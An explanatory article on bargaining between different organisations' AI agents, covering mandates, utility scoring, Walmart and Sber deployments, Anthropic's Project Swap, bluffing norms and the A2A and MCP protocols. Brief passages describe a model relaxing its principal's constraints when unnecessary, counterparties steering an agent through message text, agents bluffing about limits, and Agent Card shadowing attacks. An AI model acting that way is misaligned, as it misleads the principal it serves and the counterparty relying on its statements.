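# Negotiation between AI agents of different organisations: protocols, shared meaning and the risks of delegated bargaining

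## What it means for two organisations' agents to negotiate

In automated negotiation, software agents exchange offers until they agree or one gives up. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s. Companies adopted it later, at first for small supply contracts that human buyers had no time to discuss, and some now use it to settle prices, delivery dates and payment terms. In the best-documented commercial cases, the software bargains with a person. In a newer arrangement, one organisation's agent bargains with another's.

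An agent is software that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, without waiting for approval of each message. In current systems it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of its goals, its limits and its authority to make commitments. The counterparty is the other agent and its principal.

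### The glove purchase

Suppose a hospital group wants 1,000 cases of surgical gloves and sends its agent to bargain with a manufacturer's agent. The group's agent will pay at most 50 euros a case, because above that price the group would rather buy elsewhere. The manufacturer's agent will accept no less than 30 euros, because below that price the company would rather keep the gloves for another customer. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price a side would accept rather than walk away. The 20 euros between them is the bargaining range, and both sides gain at any price inside it.

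The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. At a price of *p* euros a case, the hospital group gains 50 − *p* on each case and the manufacturer gains *p* − 30. The price cancels out when these are added, leaving a surplus of 20 euros a case, or 20,000 euros for the order. At a price of 45 euros, the hospital group gets 5,000 euros and the manufacturer 15,000; at 35 euros, the shares are reversed. Haggling over the price alone therefore divides the surplus but cannot increase it. If both agents hold out until the talks fail, the surplus is lost.

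A deal is individually rational if it leaves no side worse off than no deal. It is efficient if it creates the largest total surplus available. A deal can be efficient without being individually rational. If the gloves sold at 55 euros, the manufacturer would gain 25,000 euros and the hospital group would lose 5,000. The total would still be 20,000, so the deal would be efficient, but a hospital group that understood it would refuse. Agreement is not always the right outcome. If the manufacturer's lowest price were 60 euros, no price would suit both sides, and a competent pair of agents would part without a deal. The share of negotiations that end in agreement, which many accounts of commercial systems report, is therefore a poor measure of an agent on its own.

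Agents can increase the surplus by bargaining over more than the price. Suppose the limits of 30 and 50 euros assume payment after 90 days. Payment after 30 days would be worth 3 euros a case to the manufacturer, which is short of cash, and would cost the hospital group only 1 euro. With early payment the manufacturer could go down to 27 euros and the hospital group up to 49, so the range widens to 22 euros and the surplus grows to 22,000. Two agents that had settled on 40 euros and 90 days would each do better by a euro a case at 38 euros and 30 days. Their first deal was individually rational but not efficient. At least one agent has to learn what the other side values to find the second deal, but bargainers often have good reason to withhold that information.

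### What the organisational boundary changes

A hospital group might also have an agent for its stockroom bargain with an agent for its budget. If one gets the better deal, the group loses little because the money stays inside it. The group owns both agents and can read and rewrite their instructions. Both can work from the same catalogue and stock figures, and a manager can overrule the outcome.

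The glove purchase has none of these advantages. The hospital group cannot inspect the manufacturer's agent and may not know which model it runs on, let alone what limits it has. The hospital group's agent works from consumption and stock figures, while the manufacturer's works from production costs and order books. The two agents may also use the same word for different things. If the manufacturer's catalogue counts ten boxes to a case and the hospital group's purchasing system counts twenty, the agents can agree on 40 euros a case without agreeing on how many boxes the hospital group has bought. A court may rule on the contract months later, but no shared supervisor can read both sides' records during the negotiation and stop an exchange that is going wrong.

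The two principals also have opposing interests on price, since every euro per case that the hospital group saves is a euro the manufacturer loses. Candour that would be useful between colleagues can therefore weaken an agent's position. If the hospital group's agent reveals that it may pay up to 50 euros, the manufacturer's agent has little reason to settle for 40. Yet both principals would rather have a deal inside the range than none, and both gain from a trade like the one over early payment. Each agent therefore needs to cooperate enough to find such trades without being so open that it gets a worse price.

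### From the contract net to language models

Some of the earliest work assumed that the agents had a common owner. In the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer with a task to assign announced it to other computers on a network, collected their bids and awarded the task to a suitable bidder. The procedure resembled a tender, but all the machines served the same system, so there was no reason for false bids. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped the assumption of a common owner in 1985 and asked what deals agents would make if each pursued its own goals.

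By 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, had built Kasbah, an online marketplace for agents. The seller, as principal, gave an agent a mandate consisting of a desired price, a lowest acceptable price (the reservation price) and a date by which to sell. The agent then lowered its asking price over time along a curve the seller had chosen. In 2002 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described an agent that negotiates over several issues at once. It searches among offers that are equally good for its own side and picks the one most similar to the counterparty's last proposal, since the counterparty may prefer that offer.

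Agents in this tradition typically followed explicit rules. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with language model agents, including how each handles a new fact. A knowledge-based system stores the fact as an entry that developers can read, edit and trace through every later inference. A language model has no such store, so either a user puts the fact into the prompt, where it lasts for that session, or a developer retrains the model, which is slow and costly.

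In a rule-based agent, the hospital group's limit of 50 euros would be a number in the program, and a correctly written rule would block an offer of 51. In a language model agent with no other safeguard, the limit is one sentence in the text the model is given. The model writes its next message by predicting plausible text, so it could still offer 51. The hospital group would have to test whether the limit holds, or enforce it with separate software.

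Language model agents can handle a wider range of situations than older systems, which failed on anything outside their rules. For example, a language model agent can read a supplier's free-form message about a delayed shipment and propose a sensible response. But Bădică and colleagues point out that this flexibility brings ambiguity, which the formal languages of earlier agent research were meant to limit. They also share a complaint common among veterans of multi-agent systems, the field that studies how several agents act together: builders of the new agents risk "reinventing the wheel" because they neglect decades of work on the same problems.

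### How far practice has gone

Walmart, the best-documented commercial case, has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of its supplier deals were standard agreements that nobody had negotiated in detail, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than they saved. In early 2021 its international division began a three-month pilot in Canada with a chatbot from Pactum, a negotiation software company. The chatbot approached 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses in its shops, such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and offered concessions on its right to terminate contracts. The chatbot could also offer suppliers opportunities to grow in exchange for discounts. Trades like these, across different issues, enlarge the surplus from a deal.

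Walmart's chatbot closed deals with 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers in an average of 11 days, with average savings of 1.5 per cent, according to *Chatbot Negotiations*, a piece from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School that draws on an article by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues. By late 2022 Walmart had extended the programme to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and was closing deals with 68 per cent of suppliers and saving 3 per cent. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, put Walmart's average savings at 7 to 10 per cent in 2023, after the company had moved from its smallest suppliers to mid-sized ones.

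The suppliers and countries changed over the course of this series, so it is not evidence that the software improved. Many of the smaller suppliers had previously received terms they could not negotiate, so the early savings measure the gain from some bargaining over none. They do not show that the chatbot would beat a skilled human buyer.

The figures on what suppliers thought of the chatbot are less reliable. The Program on Negotiation reports that 83 per cent of suppliers that closed deals in the pilot spoke favourably of it. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 83 per cent of suppliers liked being able to make a counteroffer and 67 per cent found the system easy to use. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, citing a Pactum press release, gives 83 per cent as the share that found it easy to use. All three accounts may well draw on one survey.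 The PYMNTS headline's claim that three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human comes from a Bloomberg report, which Fox Business also relayed in *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

In each of these negotiations, Walmart's buyers defined the acceptable trade-offs beforehand and left the chatbot to offer alternatives to a human representative of the supplier, who could notice an absurd proposal, telephone a colleague or stop replying. The chatbot was also more predictable than a present-day language model agent. Pactum's algorithm built negotiation scripts from scenarios that Walmart's buyers supplied, and MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, with no surprise results. Walmart's early numbers therefore show that suppliers will bargain with software and that the buyer can profit from it, but they are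 weak evidence about how two language model agents would behave with each other.

Companies have since handed more of the decision to AI. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish systems that only assist a human negotiator from those that adjust terms within set limits and those that complete a negotiation on their own. They place the shipping company Maersk in the middle group because a human expert approves the final agreement, and Walmart in the last because its software negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) described Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms.

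Pactum reports in *Capture savings your team could never reach* that it has handled more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for over 50 enterprises and secured more than 21 million dollars in discounts. That averages roughly 420 dollars a negotiation, not counting anything the buyers gained from longer payment terms.

Deals with AI agents on both sides are common in experiments but hard to find in commerce. PYMNTS reported that researchers led from the MIT Sloan School of Management ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and Anthropic's Project Deal let agents trade on behalf of the company's employees. The clearest commercial example came on 27 November 2026, when Sber, Russia's largest bank, announced a purchase by the fertiliser producer PhosAgro from an Indian supplier. According to the bank's press release, quoted by the news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime) in *ИИ-агенты из России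 и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), PhosAgro bought 100 tonnes of a reagent for processing apatite-nepheline ore for more than 30 million rupees. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, named the seller as Pharcos and converted the price to about 322,596 dollars.

PhosAgro's agent worked in GigaNetwork, Sber's platform for deals between companies' agents, while the Indian side used an agent from an Indian AI company. By Sber's account the buyer's agent asks the supplier's agent for a quotation and agrees the price, the size of the batch and the other terms of supply with it. Each agent passes a verification and acts within the authority its company has granted. Bank identification and a digital signature let the participants check who is negotiating and in whose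 name. (Sber calls GigaNetwork an A2A platform, short for agent-to-agent; A2A is also the name of a message protocol that Google introduced.)

Sber announced the deal, owns the platform, and presented the trade at a conference in its own headquarters. Chugueva called the trade a "landmark demonstration", but also wrote that the agents negotiated and executed it autonomously. Neither news report gives the agents' price limits or the number of offers they exchanged, so outsiders cannot tell how the two companies divided the surplus. The agents may have bargained hard or only filled in terms that both companies already expected. The reports also leave open whether a person approved the contract before it took effect, and whether the reagent has arrived and PhosAgro has paid.

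When Sber launched GigaNetwork in June, it said that people set the goals, fix the agent's authority and check the result, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (2026). The article also reports the bank's claim that the platform can cut transaction costs by up to 90 per cent. The bank and partner companies had already run pilots by then. Sber now plans to connect GigaNetwork to GigaCowork, its tool for building company agents, which more than 2,000 companies use, as Псковское агентство информации (the Pskov news agency) reported in *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026). Those companies are potential users of agent-to-agent deals on the platform, but the figure does not show how many have agents already trading there.

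## How a principal's wishes become an agent's instructions

Sber describes GigaNetwork as a system in which people set the goals and agents do the bargaining. A purchasing manager who has bought gloves for twenty years knows that a late delivery does more harm in January than in July, but has probably never written this down, and an agent needs it in writing. Preparing an agent's instructions takes four steps: drawing out what the principal wants, turning those wishes into a rule that ranks offers, setting limits that no offer may cross, and deciding which choices go back to a person.

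### Finding out what the principal wants

Decision researchers call the first step preference elicitation. People often have no answer ready when asked what they want, so *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help them construct their preferences. It gives an example of an agent that failed to do this. A shopper wanted an A-line dress without pockets or a hood. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, began by asking six questions, about occasion, length, colour, fabric, budget and size, before looking up what the catalogue offered. The shopper had no view yet on length. The agent ended the conversation in its fourth turn without having shown any dresses.

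Questions about concrete trade-offs usually get more useful answers. A manager asked "How important is fast delivery?" will answer "very", which an agent can do little with. It is better to ask whether the manager would take gloves in 30 days at 40 euros a case or in 10 days at 42, then raise the second price until they hesitate. If the manager hesitates at 44 euros, getting the gloves 20 days sooner is worth 4 euros a case.

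A hospital group also contains people who want different things. The finance department wants to pay late, while operating theatre staff want the gloves delivered early. If nobody settles the disagreement before the negotiation, whoever writes the agent's instructions will settle it without meaning to.

### A mandate for the glove purchase

Suppose the group hopes to pay as little as 35 euros a case. Its limit of 50 euros assumes the best terms on everything else, which are delivery in 10 days and payment after 90. Cutting the price from 50 euros to 35 is worth 15 euros a case to the group. Cutting the delivery time from 30 days to 10 is worth 4 euros, and extending the payment period from 30 days to 90 is worth 1 euro. These add up to 20 euros, and each issue's weight is its share of that total.

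| Issue | Worst acceptable (scores 0) | Best expected (scores 1) | Weight | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | 50 euros | 35 euros | 0.75 | 40 euros | 42 euros |
| Delivery | 30 days | 10 days | 0.20 | 30 days | 10 days |
| Payment | after 30 days | after 90 days | 0.05 | after 90 days | after 30 days |

A utility function turns a complete offer into one number, so that the agent can compare offers that differ on several issues at once. The simplest kind scores each issue separately, multiplies by the weights and adds. For a price of *p* euros, delivery in *d* days and payment after *t* days, the group's function is:

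*U* = 0.75 × (50 − *p*)/15 + 0.20 × (30 − *d*)/20 + 0.05 × (*t* − 30)/60

Offer A scores 0.50 for price, nothing for delivery and 0.05 for payment, a total of 0.55. Offer B scores 0.40 for price, 0.20 for delivery and nothing for payment, a total of 0.60. The agent should prefer Offer B, even though it costs 2,000 euros more. A full point on the scale is worth 20 euros a case, so Offer B's lead of 0.05 is worth 1 euro a case, or 1,000 euros on the order.

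If the manager had said the faster delivery was worth less than 3 euros a case, Offer A would have ranked first.

A weight is meaningful only for a given range of outcomes. If the manufacturer could deliver in 25 days at best, the group could gain at most 1 euro a case on delivery, and the weight would drop from 0.20 to about 0.06, however much the surgeons cared about speed. Ralph Keeney, one of the founders of this branch of decision analysis, said the most common critical mistake was to weight issues by importance without considering their ranges.

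The formula also counts every day of delay the same, at 20 cents a case. If the stockroom will be empty on day 20, a delivery on day 21 means cancelled operations, so the group should either add a steep penalty at that point or rule out later deliveries. Other things are hard to score. Jared Curhan of the MIT Sloan School of Management studies subjective value, his term for what negotiators feel about the outcome, the process and their relationship with the other side. A buyer who will need the same manufacturer in the next shortage has reason to care about subjective value, but the glove formula leaves it out.

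### Limits, and when to ask

Some requirements should stay out of the formula because no discount makes up for breaking them. The gloves must be sterile and meet EN 455, the European standard for single-use medical gloves. If the formula weighted these requirements like other issues, a cheap enough offer of unsterile gloves could win.

The mandate also needs a minimum total score, because an offer can meet the limit on every issue and still leave the group worse off than buying elsewhere. An offer of 49 euros, delivery in 30 days and payment after 30 days is within every limit in the table but scores only 0.05. The group's walk-away point, 50 euros with the best delivery and payment terms, scores 0.25, so the minimum must be 0.25. With delivery in 30 days and payment after 90, the highest price that meets this minimum is 46 euros.

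An agent may also give up on its limits too soon. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how well language models choose between asking for guidance, relaxing a constraint and going ahead. In one comparison, Claude 5 Sonnet worked through 240 matching problems, half of them solvable within the constraints. On the larger problems it chose to relax a constraint almost every time, needed or not, so it was right about half the time. These were not price negotiations, but an agent with the same habit might tell the purchasing manager that nobody sells gloves for under 50 euros when the manufacturer would have gone down to 30. A manager who is asked to relax a limit should ask to see the offers behind the request.

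MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a framework by Curhan and Jonathan Gratch. One of its main questions for companies is how much authority an agent should have and where people must keep oversight. The glove mandate could set these limits with score bands. The agent would accept offers scoring 0.45 or more on its own, send those between 0.25 and 0.45 to the purchasing manager and decline the rest. It would also send the manager anything the mandate does not cover, such as a substitute product or a three-year contract.

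Asking the user for approval more often is not always safer. Anthropic found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before work starts and can still step in later. For the glove purchase, that would mean approving the mandate and opening strategy instead of each counteroffer.

Even an attentive reviewer may follow the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers had randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Since the option was random, the analysts' own leanings cannot explain agreement that high. The trial did not involve negotiation, but a purchasing manager who sees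 only the agent's recommended deal may approve it just as readily. Showing the manager the rejected offers and their scores might help.

### Project Swap

Anthropic has measured how much of a person's taste an agent picks up in a short interview. Its *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market in which employees in six offices each swapped a book through agents running on Claude. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that 201 people took part. Each chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. The agents then pitched their books, haggled and struck deals with one another on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy. Project Deal, a looser experiment that preceded Project Swap, also began with an interview. Anthropic used that interview to write each agent's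 system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

The participants also ranked ten books, so that the researchers could score how well each agent represented its person. For each of the 45 possible pairs of books, the researchers checked whether agent and person preferred the same one. Agent and person agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

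Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, since taste in books is hard to put into words. But it is still a shaky basis for trading, because on nearly two in five pairs of books, the agent would have traded away the one its person preferred.

Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its participant loves crime novels can negotiate a very good price for a book that person doesn't want.

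Because the traders were software, the researchers could rerun every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to see that everyone, not only their own person, got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much. According to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their person's list so that every agent could get one.

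Instructions can probably have more effect in a glove purchase than these results suggest. Two people who swap books can both end up with the one they prefer, so a ruthless agent has less to gain than it would when haggling over a single price. The traders were also colleagues, and every agent ran on a model from the same developer.

The finding about missing information seems more likely to carry over. A hospital group can give its agent five years of purchase orders, which contain far more information than a five-minute chat would provide. But the orders record only what the group bought, not what it would have paid to have the gloves a week earlier, so someone still has to ask the manager.

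### Old and new principal-agent problems

Long before software agents existed, economists studied delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows or does things the other cannot observe. A hospital group's human buyer might accept a price of 45 euros for gloves to finish early on a Friday, or because the manufacturer's salesperson buys them lunch. The hospital group sees the price but cannot tell whether 42 euros was available. In a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of such arrangements into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances to the principal, and the loss that remains despite both.

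The usual remedy is to pay the buyer a share of the savings. This doesn't work on a language model, which has no pay or free time to protect. The model can still depart from what the group wants, because someone else trained it. For example, its developer may have rewarded it for being agreeable, which may make it concede too readily. The counterparty also writes much of the text the model reads during the talks, and can use that text to try to steer it.

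The mandate itself can also have gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compared a machine's stated objective to a contract that cannot cover every case. People fill the gaps in contracts with custom, law and common sense. The glove mandate, for example, omits expiry dates. A human buyer would not buy a year's supply of gloves that expire in two months, but an agent that only maximised the score would take them for a discount of a few cents. A language model may well object, because it was trained on text about hospital supplies, but the group cannot count on that and would do better to add the expiry date to the mandate.

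Monitoring an agent is at least cheaper than monitoring a human buyer. The group can try its agent on a thousand simulated manufacturers before it deals with a real one, keep every message and hold the software at a tested version, which are controls no human buyer would accept. But copies of an agent share its flaws. A model that gives way to every apologetic seller costs the group money on all its contracts, whereas a human buyer who favours one salesperson costs it money on only one.

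### The mandate as a bargaining move

A mandate can also influence the counterparty. Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, provided the other side knows it. Schelling observed that agents are useful for this because a principal can give them instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side.

In the simple version of the glove purchase, the two sides negotiate only the price. The hospital group would pay up to 50 euros a case, but it sends an agent that cannot go above 33, and the manufacturer can verify this. The manufacturer's own limit is 30, so it can gain either 3 euros a case or nothing. If it cares only about money, it accepts, and the group keeps 17 of the 20 euros of surplus. Experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers have found since the early 1980s that people often refuse splits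 this lopsided, but a software agent might accept them.

The manufacturer can use the same tactic by sending an agent that cannot go below 47 euros. If both sides do this, no price satisfies both mandates, and a deal worth 20,000 euros falls through even though both principals wanted it.

How often this would happen depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose two flexible agents would agree on 40 euros, and each side would gain 10 euros a case. If only one agent has a rigid mandate, its side gains 17 euros and the other gains 3. If both mandates are rigid, neither side gains anything. Each principal would therefore prefer a rigid mandate if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is rigid, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

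Now suppose each side writes its mandate without knowing the other's choice. In the symmetric equilibrium, each is rigid with the same probability *q*, and both choices must pay equally, because otherwise each side would switch to the better one. A flexible mandate yields 10(1 − *q*) + 3*q* euros on average and a rigid one yields 17(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.7. Both sides are then rigid in 49 per cent of cases, so about half of all possible deals fail. Each side gains an average of 5.10 euros a case, compared with 10 euros if both were always flexible.

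In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found a similar trap among competing firms. When rivals compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner can gain by rewarding a manager for sales as well as profit, because rivals produce less when they face a manager intent on selling more. If every owner does this, they all earn less than if none did.

The same two economists, working with Ehud Kalai, reached a more hopeful result in 1991. If each principal can see the contract the other has given its agent, delegation can support cooperative outcomes they could not have reached by acting directly. In the glove purchase, both agents might have instructions to accept 40 euros and walk away from any other price. Neither principal could then gain by sending a tougher agent, because the other side's agent would leave. Instructions to accept only 33 euros would be just as stable, so the theory does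 not determine which price the principals choose.

All of this requires the other side to see the mandate and believe that it will not change. A sentence such as "I am not authorised to go above 33 euros" is easy to generate, and a manager can replace an agent's instructions within a minute. The manufacturer cannot inspect the hospital group's agent, so it has little reason to believe the claim. A third party that both sides trusted could hold the mandates and vouch for them. But a public mandate is hard to adjust if the group has misjudged the market, so a limit of 33 euros would end the talks if the manufacturer's lowest price turned out to be 34.

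### What an agent owes the other side

The 33-euro limit was real, because the agent could not exceed it. An agent authorised to pay 50 euros might falsely claim the same limit, and people disagree about whether it should.

Lawyers have argued about this for half a century. Alvin Rubin, a US federal judge, proposed in 1975 that a lawyer in a negotiation must act honestly and in good faith, and may not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other party. James White, a law professor, argued in 1980 that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is the essence of negotiation. The American Bar Association's model rules are closer to White's view. They forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but under an official comment, statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact.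 Under those rules the hospital group's lawyer could probably say that the group would pay no more than 40 euros, but probably could not invent a rival quotation of 36 euros.

The case for an agent being loyal only to its client is strongest when both sides have capable agents. The manufacturer's agent protects the manufacturer's interests, and the hospital group's agent knows too little about the manufacturer's costs to judge what would be fair to it. The case for restraint rests partly on scale. A lawyer who bluffs affects a few clients, but one model may negotiate for millions of people, and if it bluffs freely, nobody can rely on what such agents say. Another reason for restraint is that the counterparty may be a person with no agent.

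Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This seems to rule out even the bluff that the bar association tolerates, though an agent can always decline to state its limit.

Anthropic evidently regards the details as unsettled. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how often an agent should check with its user. Colliander writes that the company is also weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", and has explored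 having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

A client may lose little by telling its agent to show restraint. In Project Swap, ordering agents to be ruthless gained almost nothing. According to Colliander, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones in the large study led from MIT Sloan. Neither result settles the argument about honesty, since a warm agent can lie about its limit as easily as a cold one.

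An agent's generosity is harder to defend than its honesty. The cooperative agents in Project Swap gave up better books because they had been instructed to look after everyone. If the hospital group's agent had no such instruction and paid 45 euros instead of 40 out of concern for the manufacturer's cash flow, it would be giving away 5,000 euros of the hospital group's money.

Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers looked to the rules for human representatives. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test would need a pass mark, and the 61 per cent achieved on book pairs would be low for an agent that buys surgical gloves.

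## How agents find each other and exchange offers

The hospital group's agent has its mandate, but it still has to find the manufacturer's agent, send it messages in a format it can read, and keep track of which reply belongs to which request. A message protocol sets the rules for these tasks. A bargaining protocol sets the rules for who may offer what and when, and how the talks end. Some early systems combined the two. The protocols that companies are now adopting carry messages and mostly leave the bargaining to the agents.

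### Calls for bids and labelled messages

Reid Smith's 1980 contract net combines finding agents with exchanging offers. A computer called the manager announces a task and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. The winning bidder does the work and sends back a report. It can also become a manager and subcontract part of the job.

A hospital group could buy gloves this way by asking five manufacturers to bid on an order of 1,000 cases and choosing among their bids. But each manufacturer could bid only once, so the group could not answer a bid of 44 euros by offering to pay early in return for a price of 42 euros. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later standardised a version in which the manager can reject some bidders and ask the rest to bid again.

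The original contract net has no penalty for a winning bidder that fails to do the work, so a manufacturer could bid for every order it saw and fill only the most profitable. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed that the two sides agree in advance what a contractor must pay for backing out.

FIPA also wrote a general language for agents, FIPA-ACL. Every message starts with one of 22 labels for its purpose, such as inform, request, propose, accept-proposal or reject-proposal. Other fields give the sender, receiver, conversation and reply deadline. One field names an ontology, a machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain, their properties and their relations, so that the receiver can look up what the message's terms mean.

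These labels let simple software enforce the rules of a negotiation. If the manufacturer's agent sends an acceptance when nobody has made a proposal, the group's software can refuse it without interpreting the rest of the message. An agent that cannot interpret a message can answer with the label not-understood.

Researchers used FIPA-ACL, but few businesses did. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 agent protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) blame its reliance on formal ontologies, which people had to write and update by hand. The language was also awkward to combine with the web interfaces companies were building at the time.

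FIPA defined its labels by what the sender believes and intends, which creates another difficulty that matters more between organisations. An agent may send an inform message only if it believes the content. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs. The hospital group could therefore never show that the manufacturer's agent had broken the standard.

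### Agent2Agent

Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025. That June, it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. By November the current version was 1.0.1 and 1.1 was close to release, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

In A2A, a client agent asks a remote agent to do a task. Ghumare explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) that the protocol assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the client does not see its model, memory, tools or plans. This suits negotiation because the manufacturer's agent can quote a price without showing its cost figures to the hospital group. However, A2A does not stop the manufacturer's agent from revealing its 30-euro limit in a careless message.

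Clients learn about a remote agent from its Agent Card, a structured text file normally kept at a fixed place on its owner's website. The card gives the agent's name, organisation, addresses and supported protocol versions, and explains how a client must log in. It also lists the agent's skills, with sample requests. The manufacturer's card might list a skill called "quotes for medical gloves", with the sample request "price for 500 cases, size M". If the manufacturer does not want rivals to study its services, it can reserve a fuller card for clients that have logged in.

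Anyone who can alter or imitate a card can send the group's agent to the wrong address. In an attack called shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A digital signature helps against this. The manufacturer's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and signs it with a private key. The group's software rebuilds the same form and tests the signature with the matching public key, and the test fails if even one letter of the address has changed.

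Ghumare points out that the signature on a signed card protects the card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. A fraudster can sign a card as easily as a legitimate company can, so the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) overstated what signed cards do when it advertised them as "cryptographic identity verification". Signing is also optional. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data formats, marks the name and skills as required fields but not the signatures.

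Once the client has logged in and sent a message, the remote agent either replies directly or opens a task. A task has its own identifier and is always in one of a fixed set of states:

| State | Meaning in a glove purchase |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The manufacturer's agent has received the request or is preparing a quote |
| Input required | It needs an answer from the group's agent before it can go on |
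| Authorisation required | It needs a credential or an approval before it can go on |
| Completed, failed | It has finished, or an error has stopped it |
| Cancelled | The task ended early, for example because the group called it off |
| Rejected | The manufacturer's agent will not do the task, which it may decide at the start or later |

The formal list has a ninth entry, "unspecified", for unknown states. A task that is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected takes no further messages. "Input required" makes haggling possible because it pauses the task while the other side replies. "Authorisation required" can travel up a chain. For example, if the manufacturer's agent needs the hospital group's approval, the group's agent can put its own task on hold and pass the request to the purchasing manager. Ghumare stresses that entering this state does not itself grant permission.

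The roles of client and remote agent suit a purchase better than bargaining between equals, because the client opens the conversation and the remote agent decides what state the task is in. If the manufacturer wants to offer surplus gloves to the hospital group, its agent must act as the client, and the group's agent needs its own card and server.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has governed A2A since August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. The Linux Foundation also reports production use in supply chains, finance and insurance.

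Supporting a protocol takes a company much less effort than using it regularly, however. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, wrote in September that usage remained low and that even advanced multi-agent systems still ran on a single machine. The directory APIs.io, in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 (61 per cent) conform to version 1.0, but none of these figures measures how many negotiations take place.

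### Tools, agents and advice

The Agentic AI Foundation also looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. A server lists the functions it offers and the inputs each one needs, and the agent calls a function to get a result. The hospital group's agent might read its own stock figures through MCP, then ask the manufacturer's agent for a price through A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July 2026 version dropped the opening handshake between agent and server, which makes the protocol easier to run across many machines.

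A manufacturer could also publish a price-list function over MCP, so the boundary between MCP and A2A is not sharp. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, distinguish the two by who decides what an answer means. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they explain that an MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, while an agent reached through A2A chooses which tables to consult and how to define the figure it returns. By that test, if the group's agent asks over A2A how many cases the manufacturer can ship, the manufacturer's agent decides what counts as a case.

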